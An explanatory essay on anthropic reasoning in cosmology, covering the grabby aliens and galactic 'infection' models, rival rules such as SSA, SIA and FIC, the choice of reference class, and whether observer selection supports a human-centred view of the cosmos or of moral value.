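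The model's main attraction is that it explains why humans appeared so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times as long. A planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has a million times the chance of completing six hard steps. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, Hanson and colleagues find that fewer than 1% of civilisations would normally arise as early as ours. Even if no planet lasts more than 10 billion years, six steps would put us among the earliest 11%. In the model, once grabby civilisations have filled the universe, nobody else can arise on the long-lived planets, so any civilisation that finds itself under an empty sky must be early.

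Under the best parameters for the grabby civilisations model, these civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe and expand at more than half the speed of light. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants spread too, they will meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

All this assumes that we would notice a region that aliens had changed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that an empty sky suggests that civilisations using the energy of whole galaxies are rare or absent, but doesn't rule out machines that expand quietly. It recommends looking for alien artefacts and faint signs of technology. Hanson and colleagues also allow that the changes may be too subtle for us to have noticed. In that case, expansion could be slower, and astronomers might find long circular arcs across the sky at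 the borders of alien regions.

### Is humanity a fair sample?

The deadline explains why a civilisation that arises in unclaimed space does so early, but not why we belong to such a civilisation. If each grabby civilisation fills at least 100,000 galaxies with conscious beings, nearly all observers live inside one, long after it began. We are then very unusual observers, even if our date is typical for a new civilisation. Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, this counts heavily against the model.

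One way to avoid this problem is to suppose that whatever spreads is not conscious, like the unconscious machines in the argument about AGI. Another is to limit the reference class to people whose civilisation hasn't yet spread or met anyone else. Hanson and colleagues in effect take the second option, because they compare dates of origin and don't count individuals.

Even then, our early date supports the model only under some rules. Suppose that 1% of civilisations arise as early as ours without a deadline, and 50% do with one. Under SSA with the narrower class, our date favours a deadline by 50 to one. But if the same number of civilisations have arisen so far on both hypotheses, the one without a deadline has 50 times as many in total. SIA therefore gives it 50 times the weight, which cancels the evidence from our date, as in the doomsday argument. FNC again gives the same result.

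Another possible solution to the puzzle is that planets around red dwarfs are bad places for life. Red dwarfs are smaller and dimmer than the Sun, and most long-lived stars are red dwarfs. Hanson and colleagues reply that life needn't follow the Earth's path, and that ocean worlds would avoid many of the suggested problems.

Brewer and colleagues apply full indexical conditioning (FIC) to red dwarfs. Our living near a Sun-like star is evidence about the share of all observers who live near such stars, so it counts against theories on which a large majority live near red dwarfs. Red dwarfs could still have about as many observers as Sun-like stars do, with nearly all of theirs living in the distant future. The evidence doesn't show whether poor conditions or grabby aliens limit the number of observers near red dwarfs.

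### Expansion that leaves no observers

Kipping thinks that the grabby aliens model depends too much on hard steps, which Mills and colleagues dispute. His own model has only a rate at which galaxies produce what he calls infections, the speed at which they spread, and the earliest time they can begin. An infection is anything that spreads from galaxy to galaxy and makes each one unable to produce observers like us. Self-copying machines are his main example. The fraction of the universe infected by now is

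f = 1 − e^(−kλ)

where λ is the rate at which infections begin and k is a constant (different from Hanson's) that depends on the speed and starting time.

Half the universe would be infected by now if just one galaxy in a million had produced an infection that spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, assuming infections could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. At nearly the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. The infected share also rises steeply with the rate at which infections start, from 50% to 99.9% when that rate is ten times higher.

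Kipping finds that SSA gives us little reason to prefer any value of f. In an infinite universe some regions always remain free, and anyone who wonders about infections lives in one of them. (This takes the reference class to be observers outside infected regions.) For SIA, he assumes that civilisations like ours arise at a rate proportional to λ, so the number of them that exist now is proportional to

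λ × e^(−kλ)

This is greatest when kλ = 1, at which point about 63% of the universe is infected. A lower rate would mean fewer civilisations, and a higher rate would leave them fewer places to arise.

Kipping also argues that if infections were impossible, SIA would favour a universe crowded with civilisations, which seems to contradict the fact that we see none. Anyone who uses SIA therefore needs something that keeps the number of observers down. Infections would do this, though he says other things might too.

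His assumption about proportionality is crucial, because SIA supports destructive expansion only if we assume that a fixed share of civilisations cause it. Let r be the rate at which civilisations reach our stage and q the chance that each one starts an infection, so that λ = rq. The number of observers like us is then proportional to r × e^(−krq). For a fixed q, this number peaks at r = 1/(kq), where it is proportional to 1/q, so a value of q that is ten times smaller allows ten times as many observers. Even if r can't rise any further, lowering q increases the number of observers because it leaves more of the universe habitable. SIA thus favours civilisations that are common and almost never spread, as Grace argued. Such a universe can still be silent if its civilisations are short-lived or hard to detect.

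### How much depends on the rule?

Brewer and colleagues reach a much weaker conclusion about how common life is. Suppose life could begin in N places, with probability θ at each, and that conscious observers then follow with probability φ. The probability that someone with Alice's exact memories exists is about Nθφε, and under FNC this is the whole likelihood. If Alice starts out thinking that every order of magnitude is equally likely for θ, and likewise for φ, she becomes 99.9% confident, without leaving her jail cell, that life begins in more than one in a thousand suitable places. Brewer and colleagues regard this as the presumptuous philosopher's mistake.

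FIC includes the chance that Alice is the observer selected, which removes the advantage of a large population. The likelihood becomes

ε × [1 − (1 − θφ)^N]

The term in square brackets is the probability that observers arise in at least one place. As in Bostrom's account, Alice's existence therefore shows little more than that this probability is high.

In the example with two million civilisations, both hypotheses easily meet that condition, so under FIC our existence alone leaves the probability of a late filter at 50%. But Alice also knows that her civilisation hasn't spread. If we include this in her description, as Brewer and colleagues include her birth rank, FIC gives 98%, the same as SSA with all observers in the class. FIC can therefore strongly favour a late filter, even though Brewer and colleagues use it to reach only a modest conclusion about the abundance of life. The 98% also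 depends on the beings who spread being conscious, because there must be many of them to select from.

The case against slow, visible expansion doesn't depend on these choices. If such expansion were common, many observers would see it long before it reached them, so observer selection can't explain why we see none. Only expansion close to the speed of light could be common and remain unseen by nearly all observers.

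Whichever rule we use, the hope of finding other civilisations also conflicts with the hope that ours will spread. The more civilisations there have been at our stage for each one that became grabby, the lower our own chance of becoming grabby. With n at 6, Hanson and colleagues estimate that this ratio must be over 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one to be active there now, the ratio must be over 10 million, even if civilisations last a million years. On their model, someone who gives humanity a 1% chance of becoming grabby should expect to find no trace of anyone else in the Milky Way, and finding the ruins of even one civilisation there would be a reason to lower that 1% considerably.

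## Does observer selection justify a human-centred view?

Observer selection justifies a human-centred view in some senses but not others. It establishes that the conditions humans need in order to exist filter our evidence, and it has some bearing on whether other humans are the right reference class. It gives no support to the claims that humanity has a central role in the cosmos or that human interests matter most, even if nobody else in the galaxy has reached our stage.

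### Privileged but not central

Carter introduced the anthropic principle as a reaction against "exaggerated subservience" to Copernicus. Copernicus taught astronomers not to assume that we are at the centre of the universe, but some went further and assumed that our position isn't special in any way. The most extreme version of this idea led to the steady-state theory, on which the universe looks much the same everywhere and at all times. Carter thought our situation is "not necessarily central" but is bound to be privileged to some extent. For example, we live on a warm planet, although most of the universe is almost empty space.

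Carter's *Anthropic principle in cosmology* later restated this as a choice between prior probabilities. Suppose ten of the universe's 1,000 regions have equal numbers of observers and the rest have none. What he calls the autocentric principle assigns your own region a prior probability of 1, so your surroundings are no evidence about anywhere else. The ubiquity principle assigns every region 1/1,000 and treats your own as a fair sample of the whole, even though 99% of regions have no observers. The anthropic principle assigns 1/10 to each inhabited region, so your surroundings are evidence about those ten regions but not a fair sample of the other 990.

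On this view, observer selection gives us a special place in the data, as a mousetrap does for mice, but it doesn't make us important. In his 1983 paper on evolution, Carter describes an investigation into whether mice or rats are eating the wheat in a barn. The investigators set a trap that is too small for rats, and it catches a mouse. This is no evidence against rats, because the trap would have caught a mouse on either theory unless mice were very rare.

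The filter also depends on the observer. In their 1986 book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, Barrow and Tipler restated the weak principle in terms of places where carbon-based life can evolve. Bostrom objects in *Anthropic Principles* that observers needn't be made of carbon, and that this wording prevents us from applying the principle to other kinds of observer that may exist in future. Our own data are still filtered by the needs of our kind of life, since we know that we depend on a star and a planet. A conscious machine that could work in deep space would have to correct for different conditions, because any observer's needs filter the evidence it collects.

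The biologist Stephen Jay Gould criticised the anthropic principle as if it were an attempt to put humans back at the centre of creation. Bostrom thinks the principle does nearly the opposite, because it offers an alternative to a designer. If there are many universes with different physical constants, observers will find themselves in one where the constants allow life, even if nobody chose them for our benefit.

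### Are other humans the right reference class?

Suppose there are 10 billion people on Earth and 10 trillion other conscious animals. One theory is that we are alone in the universe. Another is that there are also 990 billion intelligent aliens, but no alien animals. You start out considering the theories equally probable, then use the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to update on the fact that you are human.

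| Reference class | Chance of being human if we are alone | Chance of being human if there are aliens | Probability that we are alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| All intelligent beings | 1 | 1/100 | 99% |
| All conscious beings | 1/1,001 | 1/1,100 | 52% |

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the answer is 50% in every row, because both theories imply the same number of humans.

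The humans-only class gives the most sensible-looking answer under SSA, but only because someone using it can never learn anything about aliens from being human. Carter calls such a narrow class "scientifically sterile". His example is the age of the universe, which Dicke explained by the lifetime of stars. If we could have been any observer at any time, we can predict that the universe is about as old as a typical star, which observation could have proved wrong. We can't make that prediction from a class of humans, because all humans live at practically the same time in cosmic history.

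It is also hard to find a principle that includes all humans and only humans. *Ants are not Conscious* (2008) considers limiting the reference class to beings who can understand anthropic arguments or reflect on their own minds, but notes that this might exclude some humans or include other species. A biological test fails because, according to *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013), the class has to include everyone whose experience you couldn't tell apart from your own, including people in simulations. If you can't tell whether you are a biological human, you can't assume it when choosing the class.

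Pereira (2020), in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning*, defends the class of all conscious beings, which he also used in his argument against superintelligent machines. He thinks any narrower limit is arbitrary. If we may exclude animals or people of other centuries, we could also put every distinct thought in a class of its own, and then nothing would follow from anyone's position. That is a good reason to distrust narrow classes, but the widest class makes the answer to a question about aliens depend on whether animals such as fish are conscious. The 52% in the table assumes that 10 trillion animals are conscious, and if none are, the answer returns to 99%.

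Even the number of intelligent observers depends on how we count them. *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?* raises the possibility that a whole civilisation is a single observer, since people pass on what they learn to their descendants. If humanity is one observer and the aliens are another, our chance of being the human one is 1/2 instead of 1/100, and the probability that we are alone is 67%.

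The most useful rule comes from Friederich's *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017), which proposes that the reference class include exactly the observers you could be, given your background information. This is less strict than Garriga and Vilenkin's ideal class of observers with identical information. For example, prisoners in identical cells have different memories, but each can still treat all the cells as possible locations if those memories don't help rule any out.

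Friederich also explains why we can't settle the matter by testing different reference classes against observations, as Srednicki and Hartle suggested. A coin has a true bias, which we can discover by tossing it, but there is no true probability distribution over who you are, because you are one particular person. A prisoner who learns that her cell is blue should stop considering the red cells. It would make no sense to keep them in her class and only adjust her confidence that the class is correct.

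Under Friederich's rule, you can use a humans-only class if you already know you are human and nothing else about your position is in doubt. This class suits questions such as how many humans will ever be born. If you treat being human as background information, you also leave the aliens out of the class, and the probability that we are alone stays at 50%. But if you gave the two theories equal probability when you knew only that you were an intelligent being, learning that you are human raises the probability that we are alone to 99% by ordinary conditioning. You have to decide what counts as background before you can apply the rule, and that decision can change the answer as much as the choice of class did. The rule doesn't give humans special status, since an alien who knew its own species could exclude us for the same reason.

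### Is the method really about observers?

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that anthropic reasoning gives observers a special status it can't justify. He takes Leslie's story, in which three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 in another, and replaces the people with green balls. If you have a ball that came from either a group of three or a group of 5,000, and you know nothing about how you got it, the probability that it came from the larger group is 5,000/5,003, the same as for the people with emeralds. He concludes that the problem is how to assign probabilities when we don't know the selection process, which isn't specific to observers.

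Brewer and colleagues agree that the same inference works for objects such as rocks. They don't regard this as an objection, because the inference should work for such objects if the arithmetic is ordinary probability theory.

Burock's deeper criticism is a dilemma about statements such as "I am in the white room". If they carry information that no physical description contains, he says, the method relies on an implicit dualism, on which minds are something over and above the physical world, and a physical theory can't give such statements a probability. If a physical description is enough, there is no reason to prefer people to other physical systems, and even a car's navigation system might count as an observer. We could also practise what he calls "ant-thropics" and test cosmological theories by the sizes of the ant colonies they predict, with the advantage that an ant colony is easier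 to define than an observer.

A defender of observer-based reasoning can accept that a physical description is enough. Burock himself describes two robots that a laboratory has left on different floors of a library. One of them reads a map marked "you are here" and updates a variable that stores its location, which requires no consciousness. Until it does so, however, the robot lacks information about its location. Suppose 100 identical robots are in closed rooms, 90 painted blue on the outside and ten painted red, and a programmer has to write one guess about room colour for all the robots. "Blue" will be right for 90 of them. The programmer needs a rule for uncertainty about location even if the robots have no experiences.

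Brewer and colleagues give a similar example, in which a professor writes a program to analyse the memories of whoever uses it. Saying that the user is a random sample from N observers means only that the professor can't predict which of them will use it.

Burock argues that if experiences are indistinguishable, we can't treat them as separate outcomes, just as we couldn't give separate probabilities to 1,000 marbles that nobody could tell apart. The robot example also helps with this objection, because the programmer can count the rooms, which differ even if the robots' internal states are identical.

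The best reason to correct for observers and not for ants is that all our evidence, including our evidence about ants, comes from places people have been able to study. Suppose ants had evolved on a million planets and people on only one of them. Unless we could examine the other planets from a distance, we would have data about only one planet's ants, and that planet might be unusual. To use those ants as evidence, we would have to correct for our own presence. We wouldn't have to correct for the presence of ants in the same way unless people couldn't exist without ants.

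Burock also rejects SIA's preference for larger populations, using an example about wolves. A forest contains a pack of either five or ten wolves, with equal probability, and someone has promised to show you a wolf. Seeing it doesn't change the probabilities. If instead both packs live in the forest and you spot a wolf at random, there is a 2/3 chance it belongs to the larger pack. Burock thinks the presumptuous philosopher has confused the two situations, because only one universe is actual and we were certain to observe ourselves in it. SIA's defenders deny that our existence was guaranteed, as Olum did in his example of the numbered rooms. Burock replies that it is reasonable to think the actual universe is already settled. But we can still find evidence about something that is already settled, such as which way a coin has landed.

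His criticism therefore works against anyone who thinks the method proves that observers are metaphysically special, but not against someone who treats observers as the means of getting evidence. That defence works equally well for a robot, so it gives humans no special status either.

### Does humanity have a central role in the cosmos?

Some people have used the word "anthropic" for much larger claims. *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"* (2021) traces part of the confusion to Barrow and Tipler, who redefined Carter's terms. Carter's strong principle didn't mean that our existence causes the universe's properties, or that a god was involved. In Barrow and Tipler's version, the claim that the universe "must" allow life has "full speculative licence".

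Their final anthropic principle goes further, holding that intelligent information-processing must arise somewhere in the universe and can never die out once it has. Our existence shows that intelligence can arise, but not that it had to. It also can't show that intelligence will last, because a civilisation with only a century left could have exactly the same past as one that will survive forever. Under SSA, our early position counts against the principle if new minds in our reference class keep appearing forever, for the same reason as in the doomsday argument.

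Tipler tried to turn the principle into a physical theory, the Omega Point. If the universe eventually collapses, he argued, computers could use the energy of the collapse to run faster and faster, and so complete infinitely many computations before the end. People simulated on those computers would have endless experience in a finite time. The theory is testable because it requires a universe that will collapse. Bostrom and Ćirković dropped the claim that intelligence has to arise and treated its permanent survival as an ordinary scientific hypothesis. They found that the evidence was against it, partly because the universe's expansion appears to be speeding up.

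The final principle doesn't mention humans, but Kurzweil gives them a central place. In the *Epilogue* of *The Singularity Is Near*, he quotes Gould's remark that the great scientific revolutions have all removed humans from some pedestal. Kurzweil answers that "it turns out that we are central, after all", because human brains can model the world and human thumbs let us act on those models. Together, he argues, they started technological evolution, which he expects to continue "until the entire universe is at our fingertips". This argument is about what humans cause and doesn't rely on observer selection. It also depends on a forecast, since nearly all of the universe is still out of reach.

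To test the human-centred view, imagine 1,000 civilisations that all have clever brains and something like thumbs. Three of them reach a singularity. Historians in each of the three correctly find that their own ancestors were pivotal, because their civilisation would not have reached a singularity without them. But historians in any civilisation that reached a singularity would find this. If all three conclude that their ancestors were the centre of the cosmos, at least two are wrong. The other 997 civilisations had the same abilities, so those abilities gave a civilisation only a 0.3% chance of reaching a singularity.

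The ancestors may also have been replaceable. Suppose the three civilisations would each spread until they met another. If one had failed, the other two could have taken over its region, and the universe would have ended up just as full of technology. Its ancestors would then have affected who lives in that region much more than whether anyone does. If only one civilisation in the universe reached a singularity, its ancestors would matter far more, since nobody could have replaced them. Even that wouldn't show that the universe existed for their sake, because we might also see a single success if one civilisation got lucky.

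Dorobantu (2021), writing from a Christian point of view in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, criticises the idea that humans have a cosmic role. He groups Kurzweil with the scientist James Lovelock, who expected electronic beings to think about 10,000 times faster than we do, replace us as the leading form of life, and eventually turn all matter into information. He calls their shared view the midwife proposal because both see humanity's importance in bringing about something greater than itself. He points out that this view, though it seems modest, still gives humans a unique part in the history of the universe.

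Dorobantu's scientific objection is that a universe that tends to produce intelligence should contain a lot of it, and we see no sign of any but our own. Kurzweil admits that we are very unlikely to be the first civilisation, but replies that some civilisation has to be. The grabby aliens model supports a better reply, because it implies that anyone who sees an empty sky must be early. The silence is therefore weaker evidence against a tendency towards intelligence than Dorobantu suggests. But such a tendency wouldn't show that the universe has the purpose of producing intelligence, just as we don't infer that gas exists in order to become stars because clouds of it tend to form them.

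Dorobantu's questions about purpose are harder to answer. He asks why the universe should want to be full of intelligence, and what would happen once it was. He also argues that if this were the highest goal, people might judge a human life by how much it contributed and treat refusing enhancement as a moral failing. And if the machines were brilliant but unconscious, they could carry out the plan with no one there to experience the result.

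None of these criticisms requires religious belief, but Dorobantu's alternative does. In Christian teaching, humans bear the image of God, and God became human in Jesus. Dorobantu argues that the universe has therefore already produced beings who can have a relationship with God, so it doesn't need more advanced successors to fulfil its purpose. His argument gives humans a central role, but it depends on faith in God rather than on our position among observers. Someone without that faith has no reason to prefer his account to Kurzweil's, except that Dorobantu is more open about his assumptions.

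### Do human interests matter most?

Suppose we can give an equal benefit either to each of 10 billion humans or to each of a trillion conscious machines. The table shows the total value of each choice, where one unit is the value of giving that benefit to a billion humans.

| Premise about value | Helping the humans | Helping the machines |
|---|---|---|
| All conscious beings count equally | 10 | 1,000 |
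| Only humans count | 10 | 0 |
| A machine counts for a thousandth of a human | 10 | 1 |

The number of observers is the same in every row, but the better choice depends on the premise, and even an accurate count of observers cannot establish that premise.

Anthropic reasoning gives weights to observers, which are easy to confuse with moral weights. Carter wondered whether a physicist like Dirac should have more weight than a child who dies before learning to count. That could be a sensible question about probability, since Dirac had many more moments in which he could ask about the universe. It doesn't follow that his life mattered more than the child's. Similarly, you may leave aliens out of your reference class because you know you aren't one, but that doesn't justify harming them.

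The strongest argument for putting humans first is about relationships. Parents may feed their own child before a stranger's without believing that their child is worth more. Humans depend on one another, share a history, and have built institutions that rely on mutual trust, so perhaps we may give extra weight to one another's interests. This argument doesn't require us to be central or rare, so it would still hold if we discovered a billion other civilisations.

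People have made similar appeals to shared history to excuse favouring their own race or nation, so defenders of this argument have to explain why species is a better boundary and how far the favouritism may go. Parents may feed their own child first, but they may not let a stranger's child starve to buy their own a toy. Most humans will never meet, so their relationship is much weaker than a family's. And if machines had a shared history of their own, they could use the same argument to put machines first. At best, the argument shows that humans may give priority to humans, which is weaker than the claim that human interests matter most.

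The main rival is an impartial view, which holds that what matters is the wellbeing of conscious beings, whoever they are. Dorobantu notes that even on this view, replacing us with unconscious machines would be a serious loss. But if the machines were conscious, their pain would count as much as equal pain of ours. The view's greatest strength is that it is hard to explain why pain should matter less because of the sufferer's species. Its greatest weakness is that it could require us to make way for a larger or happier population of machines, which many people would find unacceptable.

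People who take both views seriously might give humans some limited priority, which would make the number of observers relevant to the decision. In the example, helping the humans is better only if a benefit to a human counts more than 100 times as much as the same benefit to a machine. With 10^18 machines, even a millionfold priority for humans would not be enough.
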